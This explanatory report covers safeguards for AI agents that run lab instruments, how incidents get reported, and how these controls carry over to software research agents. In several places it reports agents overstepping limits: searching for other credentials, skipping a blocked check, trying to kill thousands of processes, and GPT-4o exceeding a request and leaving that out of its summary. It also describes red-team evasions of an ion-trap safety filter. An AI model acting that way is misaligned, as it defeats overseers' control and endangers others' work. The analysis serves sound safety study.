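*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes the Toronto agent. It operates an instrument that combines liquid chromatography, which separates the substances in a sample, with mass spectrometry, which identifies them by the mass of their ions. The agent's task was to find which of six oxidising treatments best turns p-toluidine, a simple chemical, into a dye. The agent proposed the reactions, and chemists reviewed the proposal and mixed everything by hand. Four strengths of each treatment and four controls filled 28 wells of a plastic plate. The agent then chose which well the instrument should sample next and interpreted the result of each measurement, called an injection.

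Before a campaign, the agent drafts its own limits from the researcher's instructions and shows them on a card in the chat window. The card lists the objective and how to score it, the instrument method, the wells the agent may use, the volume of each injection and the maximum number of injections. The researcher approves or denies the card as a whole. Once approved, the card defines what the agent is permitted to do, and software outside the language model checks every later request against it.

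A separate switch, labelled "Agent execution", controls whether the agent may act on its own. The researcher can turn it off at any time, and doing so takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything. While the switch is on, the agent can also submit single injections outside any campaign.

Each request for an injection passes through several checks:

1. On the laboratory server, software checks the emergency stop, the execution switch, the campaign limits and the method.
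2. The database service confirms that the sample exists and that the researcher has access to its project, then opens a record for the measurement.
3. A program on the instrument's own computer locks the instrument for this session and checks that the method is on an approved list, that the queue has room and that the instrument is ready.
4. Immediately after submission, the software checks the instrument's status in case the run failed to start.

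If a check fails, the agent receives an error message with the reason. When a measurement finishes, a background program copies the file into the project and starts a new turn for the agent. The agent reads the campaign's saved state each turn, so restarting the software does not end the campaign.

### Twelve refusals in 465 calls

During the campaign the agent made 465 tool calls, of which the checks refused or deferred 12.

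| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Laboratory server |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument computer |
| The execution switch was off | 1 | Laboratory server |
| The queue was full | 1 | Instrument computer |

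Only the refusal caused by the switch concerned the agent's authority. The agent had tried to inject a sample before the researcher allowed it to, and after the refusal it posted the request in the chat for the researcher to review. The other refusals prevented duplicates and scheduling conflicts. The agent never requested an unapproved method or tried to exceed the budget, so the campaign did not test those limits.

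Nine of the refusals came from checks in the same process that runs the agent. As Liu and colleagues describe the system, only this process enforces the injection budget and the list of permitted wells. A fault in it could therefore disable both the agent and those limits, though the instrument computer would still check the method and the queue.

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. This shows that the agent could work for hours without help, but no check had to stop it in that time.

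The scientific result is well supported. Potassium permanganate at the highest strength produced the most dye, about 30% of the theoretical maximum. The next three treatments gave at most about 8% of permanganate's signal. Separate software measured the same peaks and also put permanganate far ahead. The team then made the dye by another route and ran it through the instrument to confirm that the agent had identified the right substance, a direct check that the A-Lab's original results lacked.

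The best strength is less certain than the best treatment. From the weakest to the strongest permanganate, the signals were 30, 78, 27 and 100, with the best well set to 100. Each condition had only one well, so this uneven pattern could reflect the chemistry or a mistake in preparing the plate.

### Changes that avoided the approval card

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign's database record. The researcher had the authority to make this change, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But anyone with write access to the record could widen the agent's permissions in the same way, without a new approval. A simple amendment step could show the old and new limits side by side for the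 researcher to confirm.

The budget also covered only part of the agent's work. With the execution switch on, the agent had already made 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign. Including these and a blank sample used to develop the method, the total came to 32 injections, more than even the larger limit. A facility that wants to cap an agent's use of an instrument should count every injection, however it was requested.

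Liu and colleagues report that nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. The stop is meant to refuse new submissions and keep the background program from waking the agent, while letting a running injection finish. Pressing it once during a trial campaign would have given some evidence that it works. The team also did not test whether a bad result could pause the campaign until a person reviewed it.

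The checks also do not detect chemical hazards in the approved plan, because they only test whether a request matches it. The risk was small in this campaign because chemists had reviewed the reactions and the agent only measured finished samples. But the team next wants the agent to choose which reaction to prepare. For that, the team suggests that a separate chemical-safety agent assess the hazards before a person approves the limits.

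### How the budget changed the search

Because the researcher asked for every well, the real campaign could not show how effectively the agent chooses wells when measurements are scarce. The team replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned a well's stored result only after the agent selected that well. They used the simulator to run 23 campaigns with Claude Opus 5, on budgets from 1 to 28 injections.

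No campaign with one or two injections found the best well. With four injections, two out of three did, and with eight or more, all did. The agent typically reached the best well around its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

Random choice is a weak comparison. A chemist who started with the highest strength of each treatment and went down the plate would have reached the best well on the fifth injection, or on the sixth if the chemist retried a failed well along the way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such fixed schedules could exploit the plate's layout, but leave the comparison to future work.

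With a budget of 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and reached the best one only at its 21st injection, although the prompt still told it to minimise injections. The team ran only one campaign with this budget, so the behaviour may not be typical. If it is, a researcher who sets a high limit just to be safe could make the agent search less efficiently. The team recommends that the approved objective specify whether finding the best condition quickly or covering the whole plate matters more.

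### A token for each command

An ion trap holds charged atoms in a vacuum with electric fields, while lasers cool them and measure their state. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent write its own programs for such a trap. ARTIQ, the control software, times laser pulses and voltages to the nanosecond. An agent that writes new code can design new experiments, but a wrong value could damage the equipment.

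The agent can connect only to a program called the safety filter. The filter forwards a command only if it has a token, a digital permission that matches the command's exact contents. For most scripts, software issues the token after three checks:

1. A syntax checker looks for forbidden code, such as commands that would reach the host computer.
2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script and lists every hardware operation it would perform.
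3. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limits that the operator has set for that device.

If the simulator is unavailable or can't reach a clear result, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person. Actions that could do irreversible harm also need a token from a person, as does any use of instruments that the simulator doesn't cover. A person can make a token valid for several uses and revoke it at any time. The filter always blocks commands to the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

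Matching the token to the script's contents prevents the agent from getting approval for one command and running another. Suppose a laser's amplitude is limited to 0.5, and the filter approves a script that sets the amplitude to 0.3. If the agent changes the value to 0.9 before running the script, the contents no longer match the token, so the script has to pass the checks again. If the approval were instead tied to the script's file name or to the agent's session, the changed script would run. The agent also can't use a token twice or with a different tool.

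But the token does not record the limits that were in force when the filter approved the script. To save time, the filter stores its approvals and issues new tokens for identical scripts without another simulation. If the operator later lowers the amplitude limit to 0.2, the old script can still set 0.3 until the operator deletes the stored approval. A safer design would store the version number of the limits with each approval and repeat the check whenever the version changed.

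### What the attacks found

Wang and colleagues attacked the filter with 1,932 scripts and about 250 tests of its internal interfaces, using a second trap's control system at the University of Maryland with live control hardware but no ions. The filter rejected every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit, even when the script hid the value in a recorded pulse sequence or built it up over many repetitions. The team also could not reuse a single-use token or alter the log. The filter approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts in the test set.

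Some attacks succeeded. The simulator always treats the light detector's photon count as zero, so it follows only one route through a script. It therefore skips any step that raises the laser power only after photons arrive. The syntax checker catches obvious versions of this, but the attackers could evade it by passing the measurement through intermediate variables. The simulator also omits some features of the real device drivers, so the hardware may behave differently from the simulation.

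A more basic gap is that software that scans the file repository can run agent-written files before the filter reviews them. The team left this route open to keep the agent efficient but plans to close it. An agent could bypass the filter this way during ordinary work, which includes saving and scanning files.

The paper is inconsistent about how the filter treats devices that the operator has not listed. In the description of the design, the filter blocks them and asks a person, but in the summary of the attacks, it lets them through. A laboratory should test this before relying on the filter, since staff could easily forget to list a new device.

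Every disguised script that got through used some indirect form of code that none of the ordinary calibration scripts needed. The team therefore plans to replace the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code. This would reject some unfamiliar but harmless scripts, which is usually a less serious mistake than running a dangerous one.

### Workload, flexibility and gaps

| | Toronto instrument | Duke ion trap |
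|---|---|---|
| Work for people | Approve each campaign and turn on the switch | Set limits for each device, then approve sensitive actions |
| Agent's freedom | Choose and repeat wells using one fixed method | Write new experiments within the device limits |
| What can get through | Poor choices within the plan, hazardous chemistry | Pointless experiments, devices or code that the checks do not cover |

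People at Duke did more work than the number of approvals suggests. The agent built most of a five-stage calibration without advice, but it needed repeated help to cancel magnetic noise from the mains power supply. It kept adjusting two overall settings after this had stopped helping, and several times it declared the job finished too early. When the team later asked the model the same physics questions separately, it answered correctly. With the operator's guidance, the agent increased the time the ion kept its quantum state from about 0.2 milliseconds to 1.5 milliseconds. The filter could not have signalled that the agent was stuck, because every command was within the filter's limits. The team has not yet run the system unattended for a long period.

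The Toronto agent needs less attention but can do less. Changing its plan requires a new approval or a way around that requirement, as the researcher found after 20 minutes. The Duke agent can redesign an experiment without new approval because the limits are set on the devices and apply to every experiment. However, Wang and colleagues describe no overall budget for ordinary scripts, so the agent could spend days on harmless but useless measurements.

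The two methods could be combined, with a campaign approval limiting the purpose and total number of runs, and tokens used to check each command. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) presents a stricter arrangement, in which a fixed program checks the values in each request and allows one job at a time, and a human must approve changes to the control code.

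### Checking commands against a model of the bench

The filter at Duke checks the operations in each script but not the state that earlier scripts left behind. This would not be enough for a robot that moves liquids, because the same command can be safe when a well is full and useless when it is empty. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's VERID, which keeps a digital model of the bench and updates it as the robot works. The model includes the position of each container, the volume in each well and the supply of pipette tips.

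VERID tries every block of commands on a copy of this model before the robot can run it. It repeats the check against the current state just before execution, in case something has changed. In supervised runs, an operator's approval, like the ion trap's tokens, applies only to the script that passed.

In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips needed at least 72.0 millimetres, but the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so VERID rejected the move. The agent mixed the liquid with seven tips instead. This was mechanically safe but spoiled the measurement, because dye stuck to the inside of the seven wet tips and later washed into the samples, adding about 41% to the small doses. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so it seemed to deliver too little. The agent found the cause by leaving a different tip dry and seeing the apparent fault move to that tip.

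In another test, the agent was supposed to halve the concentration of four dyes at each of 11 steps, but three of them became only 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker each time. At 1.45 times per step, 11 steps dilute a dye about 60-fold instead of the intended 2,000-fold or so. The agent suspected poor mixing, but an operator had to watch the video to find the cause. The tips were pressing against the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had also collected. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing over a greater height almost completely fixed the problem.

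These tests show that VERID can catch impossible movements and that its records help people and agents find errors afterwards. Delley and colleagues also describe rules against dangerous combinations of chemicals, but they used only food dyes and water, so they did not test those rules. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Google regards its wet-laboratory system as a research prototype and that scientists still check the protocols and supervise the robots.

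People could also let an agent write the rules. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), a safety agent uses a digital model of the laboratory to generate the limits that all physical commands must satisfy. This would save work in a new laboratory, but a mistake in the model could affect both the plan and the limits meant to catch the plan's errors.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes more formal boundaries, some of which VERID's design draws on. It describes the laboratory's state as a list of numbers, such as temperatures, pressures and positions, and defines a function h that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. A controller then has to satisfy a condition that, in its simplest form, is:

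dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive number that determines how quickly the state may approach the boundary. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100°C, so h is 100 minus its temperature, and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 90°C the temperature may rise by at most 1°C per minute, and at 99°C by at most 0.1°C per minute. If the agent requests heating that would raise the temperature by 3°C per minute at 90°C, the controller substitutes the nearest setting that keeps the rise to 1°C per minute. A temperature limit alone would allow fast heating right up to 100°C, when it might be too late to stop. But the method requires an accurate prediction of how the temperature will respond and enough cooling to obey the limit, and both may be lacking in a runaway reaction.

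The proposal also sets a fixed order of steps for each action: create a request, lock the equipment, simulate the action, check the simulated result against the limits, perform the action and confirm the outcome. *Safe-SDL* reports no experiment of its own. It relies on benchmarks in which language models overlooked laboratory hazards, and on other groups' systems. It credits one of these systems, Osprey, with requiring human approval of every plan, although users of the 2025 version could switch that review off.

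In its most striking example, a simulation predicts that the temperature will jump to 300°C if an agent adds all of a catalyst at once. The software rejects the command, and the agent adds the catalyst over 30 minutes instead. The paper presents this as a documented intervention but does not name the reaction or give the underlying measurements. VERID's tests with dyes support simulating an action before carrying it out, but neither paper reports a laboratory test of the controller that limits how fast a reactor may approach its boundary.

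## What the incident records show

An incident record would supply the details missing from Safe-SDL's overheating example. The published accounts of the machine-learning controllers discussed so far include lost plasmas, tripped beams and wasted plates, but no injuries or lasting equipment damage. These accounts are research papers, mostly by the developers, so they are weak evidence of what the facilities' own incident files contain.

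The incident records are reassuring only to the extent that someone would have recorded and published a serious accident. Accelerator laboratories have published thorough records of conventional faults, so such reporting is possible.

### Two accidents without machine learning

On 19 September 2008, CERN staff were raising the current in one sector of the LHC, without beam, when an electrical joint between two magnets failed. The next day, CERN (2008) announced that the joint had probably melted and that repairs would take at least two months. CERN published a full account, *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008), on 5 December.

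The joint should have had almost no resistance. CERN Courier's *Mobilizing for the LHC* (2009) explains that a small resistive zone probably developed in it as the current rose. Electrical arcs followed, and helium escaped into the vacuum jacket around the magnets. The pressure pushed some magnets off their supports. CERN decided to remove 53 magnet units, about a quarter of those in the sector, and rebuild 39 of them with new cores. By December it expected the sector to be ready for power at the end of June 2009, more than nine months after the fault.

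The accident destroyed the faulty joint, so its exact origin will "always remain speculative", according to the December report. CERN staff reproduced similar defects in the laboratory by departing from the assembly procedure. They also measured joints in other sectors. The joints that CERN had assembled in the tunnel were sound, but two joints inside magnets had resistances far outside the expected range. Both had passed their tests at full performance, so passing those tests did not show that a joint was free of defects.

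To address the cause of the accident, CERN engineers designed a system to detect abnormal resistance throughout the machine, which needed about 2,000 extra electronic crates and 160 kilometres of cable. To limit the damage from any future accident, they also planned to enlarge the pressure-relief openings, eventually by a factor of 40, to cope with twice the helium flow of the first.

CERN said in October that the safety systems had performed as expected and that nobody had been in danger. But the relief devices were too small, because their designers had assumed a slower leak. Equipment can work as designed and still fail to contain an accident, so a useful incident record includes the design assumptions as well as how the equipment performed.

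In a 2022 accident at cERL, a continuous beam made a hole in a screen. According to Obina, staff stopped the machine, checked the superconducting cavity and the electron gun, and notified the radiation safety office. They found no effect outside the shielding. The machine-mode system now monitors the laser's actual pattern at all times and checks that the laser, screen and shutter are in a consistent state before it gives permission.

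Obina's main lesson is that staff should check the protection system whenever they add or change equipment, and that a third person should carry out a dry run. At cERL, that person could have left the mode flag on bursts, set the laser to continuous and checked whether the system still gave permission to open the shutter. With the electron gun off, the test would have put no beam on the screen.

Obina also stresses precise timestamps. The shutter was open for 0.4 seconds, but the clocks of different systems agreed only to within about half a second, so timestamps alone could not reliably establish the order of events. A fast learned controller would make this problem worse. The network at TCV issues 5,000 sets of voltages in half a second, and investigators would have to work out which came before the fault.

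Machine learning caused neither accident. The LHC's failure began in a joint, and cERL's followed a manual change of settings. Staff at cERL used Bayesian optimizers to tune the beam, but these were not involved in the accident.

### What US laboratories have to report

Most of the American accelerators and light sources discussed so far belong to the Department of Energy. The Department of Energy's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017) is the order that defines which events they must report. It has three levels: high, low and informational. These are some of the triggers that could apply to an accelerator or an automated laboratory:

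| Event | Level |
|---|---|
| A death, or an injury that requires at least five days in hospital | High |
| A fire that disrupts normal operations for more than four hours | High |
| An unplanned explosion that disrupts normal operations | High |
| A formal shutdown for safety reasons, ordered by senior managers | High |
| An external radiation dose more than 100 millirem above the expected dose | Low |
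| An unintended shutdown that has an adverse effect on safety | Low |

These triggers depend on the consequences of an event, not on the kind of controller. A serious fire counts whether a neural network's mistake or a person's started it. A routine beam trip, a rejected command or a wrong scientific result would not meet any of the triggers.

The reporting rules have also changed, which makes old and new totals hard to compare. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Note regarding Document 4.3* describes an earlier revision that cut the number of criteria from 129 to 69. Financial losses no longer counted as occurrences, so a high repair cost alone no longer made an event reportable.

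Berkeley Lab, which operates the Advanced Light Source, applies the order through its safety manual. Staff must notify the department within two hours of classifying an event as high or low level, and a high-level event requires a final report within 60 days. Events that meet none of the criteria, and some informational events, typically stay in the laboratory's own records.

Most of the reporting criteria have clear thresholds, but a general category for management concerns requires judgement. That category has historically accounted for about 30% of Berkeley Lab's reportable occurrences. Division directors decide the doubtful cases.

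If the accident at cERL had happened at Berkeley, a hole in a screen with no effect outside the shielding would not have met the criteria for injuries, fires or radiation doses. It would have been a high-level event if senior managers had formally halted operations. Otherwise, it might have counted as a management concern or as an operational event that affected safety. Two careful directors could classify it differently, and one of those classifications would leave it out of the national database.

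Even if an event reached the database, a later search might not connect it with machine learning. Berkeley Lab requires standard cause codes in final reports on high-level events, but for lower levels the first written notification is also the final report. The order cites a causal-analysis standard from 2011, which predates all the learned controllers discussed here. An investigator would therefore probably have to file a network's error under a broad heading, such as a design problem, and mention the network only in the description. An archived Department of Energy page offers a search guide for account holders, which suggests that outsiders cannot freely search those descriptions.

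Berkeley Lab's manual also exempts visitors who are not working under contract to the laboratory. This could matter at a light source, where visiting teams run many of the experiments and may bring their own software.

The department has a separate order on accelerator safety, which applies before an accident. It requires each accelerator to operate within an approved safety envelope, a set of limits and controls, and it requires a review of changes that might create hazards outside that envelope. An optimizer that can choose only settings within the existing limits may not need a new review. That is reasonable if the limits hold whether a person or a program sets the magnets, but the safety reviews may therefore not show which accelerators use machine learning.

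### Universities and self-driving laboratories

The American rules do not cover the agent at the University of Toronto or the robots at Liverpool. University laboratories have also long had poor records of conventional accidents. Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer* argues that data on the hazards in academic laboratories are too sparse, although major accidents happen regularly. In 2017, The Analytical Scientist made a similar complaint about unintended reactions and near misses, which are often recorded in internal files that are hard to find even within the same company.

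*Cases of near misses in chemical laboratories of universities and their countermeasures* (Akitsu and Nakane, 2024) sorts near misses into categories and includes comments from graduate students. It lists carelessness, ignorance, disregard for procedures and poor training among the causes. These explanations may suit a student at a bench, but they could be misleading for an automated system. The operator at cERL forgot to change a setting, and a form with a box for carelessness would have made it easy to blame the operator. Obina instead blamed the protection system, and the resulting repair works even when someone forgets.

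*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024; published in *Nature Reviews Chemistry* in 2025) compares the development of these laboratories with that of self-driving cars and calls for safeguards against potential accidents that "range from near-misses to catastrophic failures". The comparison can help a laboratory decide what to prepare for, but it cannot provide an accident rate, which would require counts of both accidents and operating hours.

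A safety file would also omit some of the failures that matter most to science. For example, outside chemists and a journal correction revealed the problems with the A-Lab's disputed materials, which no safety office had a reason to record.

### Tests that count every error

Controlled tests avoid the reporting problem because the experimenters examine every run. One such test used an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a sharp tip at the end of a small flexible beam called a cantilever. Lowering the tip incorrectly can break it or scratch the sample.

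*Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents connected to a real atomic force microscope. The researchers wrote 100 tasks, from changing one setting to taking an image and calculating the friction, and ran each task three times with each of four language models. The published version, *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, reports that GPT-4o failed in 29% of runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 52%, Llama 3.3 in 61% and GPT-3.5 in 67%.

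Most of GPT-4o's failures were faulty code, which often stops with an error message. GPT-4o did not follow its instructions in 5.7% of runs, about 17 of 300. (The preprint gives 15%, but only the lower figure is consistent with the total.) In one of these runs, the user asked it only to change the cantilever selected in the software. GPT-4o made the change, then brought the tip to the surface and scanned an image. Its final message listed all three actions without mentioning that the user had requested only one.

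Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the models may act from memory instead of following instructions. The agent's prompt listed the steps for taking an image in order: set the parameters, approach the tip "if directed to do so", and scan. The condition did not stop GPT-4o, which may have continued to the end of the list rather than acted from memory.

The team's safeguards would probably not have prevented this error. The team withheld the documentation for critical operations, such as laser alignment and calibration, but classed control of the tip as a general operation. They decided against requiring human approval because it would slow the system down. A narrower safeguard, such as a tool that lowers the tip only when the user has asked for an image, could have added little delay. Withholding documentation is also weaker than blocking a command, because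 a model might have learned the command in training.

All four models are at least about two years old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But this type of error still occurs. The 2026 Toronto agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had allowed it to, and a check outside the model blocked the attempt.

In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State measured errors in experimental plans produced by AI agents. The agents turn a chemist's request into instructions for a robot that dispenses chemicals into vials. The team tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, ten times each, and compared the plans with procedures written by people. The versions used one agent or several, with or without a reasoning model, calculation tools and a step in which the system checks its own plan.

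The team scored the steps and the chemical amounts separately. For the steps they used the F1 score, which is high only if the plan includes most of the required steps and few unnecessary ones. A perfect plan scores 1, and the best version averaged about 0.87. For the amounts they used a normalised error:

nRMSE = √(average of (planned amount − correct amount)²) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

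The best version had an average error of about 0.03. Using reasoning models reduced the error most. On one of the harder experiments, a single agent had an error of 0.25 without reasoning and 0.10 with it. The weaker models often treated a 1% solution as if it were the pure chemical.

An error as small as 0.03 can hide a serious mistake in a minor ingredient. In two of the experiments, each 2-millilitre reaction needs 100 microlitres of catalyst solution. If the correct amounts range from 0 to 1,000 microlitres, an error of 0.03 corresponds to 30 microlitres, which would hardly matter for the water but would change the amount of catalyst by 30%.

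The agents also left out steps that the request did not mention. They skipped a required step, cooling to 25°C, about half the time when the request omitted it but almost never when the request included it. A chemist might consider this step too obvious to write down.

AutoLabs gives its agents the robot's limits in a prompt, and a language model then checks the finished plan. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee the plan will stay within those limits. In *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Panapitiya says that models tend to lose track of their instructions as a conversation grows, so the team divided the work among several agents. Ordinary code translates the plan for the robot, and a person has to review it before anything runs.

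A person who answers the agent's questions or approves its plan can miss errors too. An expert on the robot improved most of the plans but overlooked missing stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and an unnecessary delay. Only one expert took part, so the study cannot show how common such mistakes are. With input from three data scientists and software engineers who knew little chemistry, the simpler plans were worse on average than when the system was only told to use its best judgement. The value of requiring human answers or approval therefore depends on how well the person knows the equipment.

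The team ran all five experiments in the robot's simulation mode but only the two simplest on the real machine. *Labference* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether an agent responds appropriately to the actual outcome of its previous action, which a written plan cannot show.

### Why the record is thin

A laboratory can have no accidents on record even if its agent has a high error rate in tests. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions in 6% of runs, one in ten of those cases involves a dangerous movement, and the interlocks stop 99 out of 100 dangerous movements. There would then be 6 accidents per 100,000 runs. A laboratory that makes 1,000 runs a year would expect about one accident every 17 years, even though its agent would exceed its instructions more than once a week.

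The small number of incident reports could mean that the controllers have run for very little time, that they rarely make dangerous mistakes, that interlocks stop those mistakes, or that nobody reports the resulting incidents. Facilities could collect data to distinguish between these explanations, since each implies a different pattern.

| Explanation | Hours under learned control | Interlock trips and refused commands | Serious events in the logs but not in the reports |
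|---|---|---|---|
| Little use | Few | Few in total | Few |
| Reliable controllers | Many | Few per hour | Few |
| Effective interlocks | Many | Many per hour | Few |
| Poor reporting | Any number | Any number | Many |

Tokamak networks and language-model agents probably have few recorded accidents mainly because they have been used so little. The networks have mostly controlled plasmas for a few seconds at a time, and many of the agent papers describe a single campaign or a few sessions. An agent with 300 accident-free hours could still have an accident every 100 hours on average, by the same reasoning as for the assistant at the Advanced Light Source.

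Operators at SACLA and other accelerators run optimizers routinely, so low use cannot explain the lack of reported incidents. Interlocks and reporting thresholds probably matter more. If an optimizer causes too much beam loss, an interlock trips the machine, the operators restart it, and no reportable event has occurred. An early optimizer at Fermilab repeatedly violated its constraints, but outsiders know this only because the team mentioned it in a paper about the improved version.

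Comparing trip rates would show how much the interlocks are compensating for the controller. If the beam trips 12 times in 1,000 hours of tuning by an optimizer and 4 times in 1,000 hours of hand-tuning, the optimizer is producing dangerous settings more often, even if neither has damaged anything. The baseline has to be hand-tuning on similar tasks, because a machine that nobody is adjusting trips less often.

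An auditor could test whether reporting works by sampling serious events from the control system's logs and looking for each one in the incident files. Staff could also stage a harmless fault, such as a blocked motor, and see whether anyone files a report. In a laboratory with cameras, a system like the one Munguia-Galeano and colleagues built could record near misses automatically, although someone would first have to remove the many false alarms.

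Each incident report should also state whether a learned controller was active, which version it was, what it was allowed to change and which check stopped it. Many facilities already store much of this information, but in separate logs whose timestamps may not match. Publishing totals need not take much work. The Toronto team reported 12 refusals in 465 tool calls, with the reason for each. If every facility published the same few numbers each year, readers could compare facilities.

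## How far these safeguards carry over to autonomous research agents

Some research agents work entirely in software, writing code, running training jobs and analysing data on shared computers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs such agents overnight to raise its evaluation scores, and engineers review the finished code in the morning. Such agents have no magnet or robot to break, but they can destroy data, waste computing time or report a false result.

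The safeguards at scientific facilities work best when an instrument can measure the danger, something outside the controller enforces the limit, and the equipment has a safe state to fall back to. An accelerator usually meets all three conditions, but a tokamak often lacks a safe state.

### One agent for one night

Suppose a team wants to know whether filtering out low-quality text from training data makes a small language model more accurate. The team gives an agent 500 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), a credential for the computer cluster, and access to a data store that three other teams also use. The agent starts at 6 p.m., and the team will look at the results at 9 a.m.

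Computing time meets all the conditions. The cluster's scheduler counts GPU-hours exactly, runs under an account that the agent can't change, and can refuse or stop a job. A stopped training job can usually resume from its last saved checkpoint, so the team loses little.

A limit on total GPU-hours is loose by itself, however. If the agent launches a faulty job on 64 GPUs at 3 a.m., the job will have used 384 GPU-hours by 9 a.m. With an added limit of 16 GPUs at a time, it could waste at most 96 GPU-hours in those six hours. The optimizer at Los Alamos had a similar pair of limits, one on the size of each step and one on the overall range.

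The data store is harder to protect. The storage service can count the files the agent deletes but can't measure their value to the other teams. It can still enforce a limit from outside the agent, by letting the agent read the shared data but write only to its own folder.

If the agent does need to change shared data, stopping is safe only at certain moments. Suppose it loses its connection while converting files to a new format, leaving half of them in the old one. Another team's job may then crash or, worse, read only half the data without reporting an error. Du and colleagues warn that an operation across several systems may complete only partially. They want each workflow to define its partial failures and include reviewed steps for recovering from them. Here, the agent could write a complete new copy and switch to it only at the end.

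The scientific conclusion meets none of the conditions. Suppose the agent reports that the filter raised accuracy from 71% to 76%, but some of the test questions were in the filtered training data. The model has partly memorised the answers, and the gain is false. No meter detects this, so an outside mechanism has no limit to enforce. Shutting down the agent does not help if others have already started to build on the result.

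### Budgets, credentials, locks and logs

Four facility safeguards have close counterparts for this agent.

| Safeguard | Facility example | Research agent's version | What can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Toronto's cap on injections | Caps on GPU-hours and on processors in use | Jobs charged to another account |
| Narrow credential | A gateway's list of writable PVs at the Advanced Photon Source | Read the shared data, write to one folder | Other credentials on the same computer |
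| Lock | Bluesky's single slot for plans | One writer at a time for each dataset | Programs that do not check the lock |
| Log | Osprey's record of each command | The scheduler's and storage service's own records | Actions on systems that keep no record |

Some of these safeguards are easier to implement in software than in hardware. A cloud service can issue a credential that expires at a set time, and a storage service can keep old versions of every file. But a research agent can usually use a general-purpose computer, which gives it many more ways to get around a limit than a beamline agent with a short list of tools has.

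Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, an agent's credential failed partway through a task, and the agent began searching configuration files for others. In another, a check blocked a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Both agents were trying to finish the job a user had given them, and neither was under attack.

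A shared cluster also needs limits on what an agent can do to other people's work. During a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. Anthropic reports that an automatic check caught the commands before they took effect. A scheduler that lets each account stop only its own jobs would protect other people's work more reliably, provided the agent has its own account.

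### Actions without a safe range

Engineers can give a magnet a maximum current, but a delete command has no equivalent limit. A cap on the number of files could block the removal of 10,000 temporary files, which may be routine, and still let an agent delete another team's only copy of one file. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The command was valid, but the job might have belonged to someone else. PACMAN's clamps at DIII-D have a related weakness, because a permitted heating power can be wrong for the plasma at that moment.

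When nobody can define a safe range for an action, the best substitute is often to make the action reversible. For example, delaying a deletion by two days gives the data's owner time to object. Some actions can't be made reversible, such as publishing confidential data, which nobody can reliably retract.

A coding agent may also be able to edit its own limits. The network at TCV could output only 19 voltages, so it could not change the power supplies' limits. Users often keep a coding agent's permissions in an ordinary file, as facilities do with Osprey's approval rules. Anthropic's default rules block an agent from changing its own permission settings, but keeping the limits on a machine where the agent has no write access is safer.

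Users loosen the limits as well. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, and so almost any action, because Python can delete files and contact other computers. A research agent needs Python constantly, so its users have a strong reason to create a rule that allows any Python program.

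Plausible wrong results are the hardest problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many did look at the code, but they ran generic checks that could not expose the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

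In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". A false gain of five percentage points doesn't alert a team in the same way, especially if the team was hoping for a gain.

Ginkgo's plates contained known amounts of protein, which made one of GPT-5's mistakes obvious. The team with the language model could do something similar by keeping a fresh set of test questions that the agent's credential can't access, and having separate software score the final model on them once. If accuracy on those questions is still 71%, the gain was false. This would expose leaked test questions, but not an unfair comparison, such as one in which the filtered model also trained for longer. Finding errors of that sort can take a lot of specialist work, as the dispute over the A-Lab's materials shows.

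### A database deleted in nine seconds

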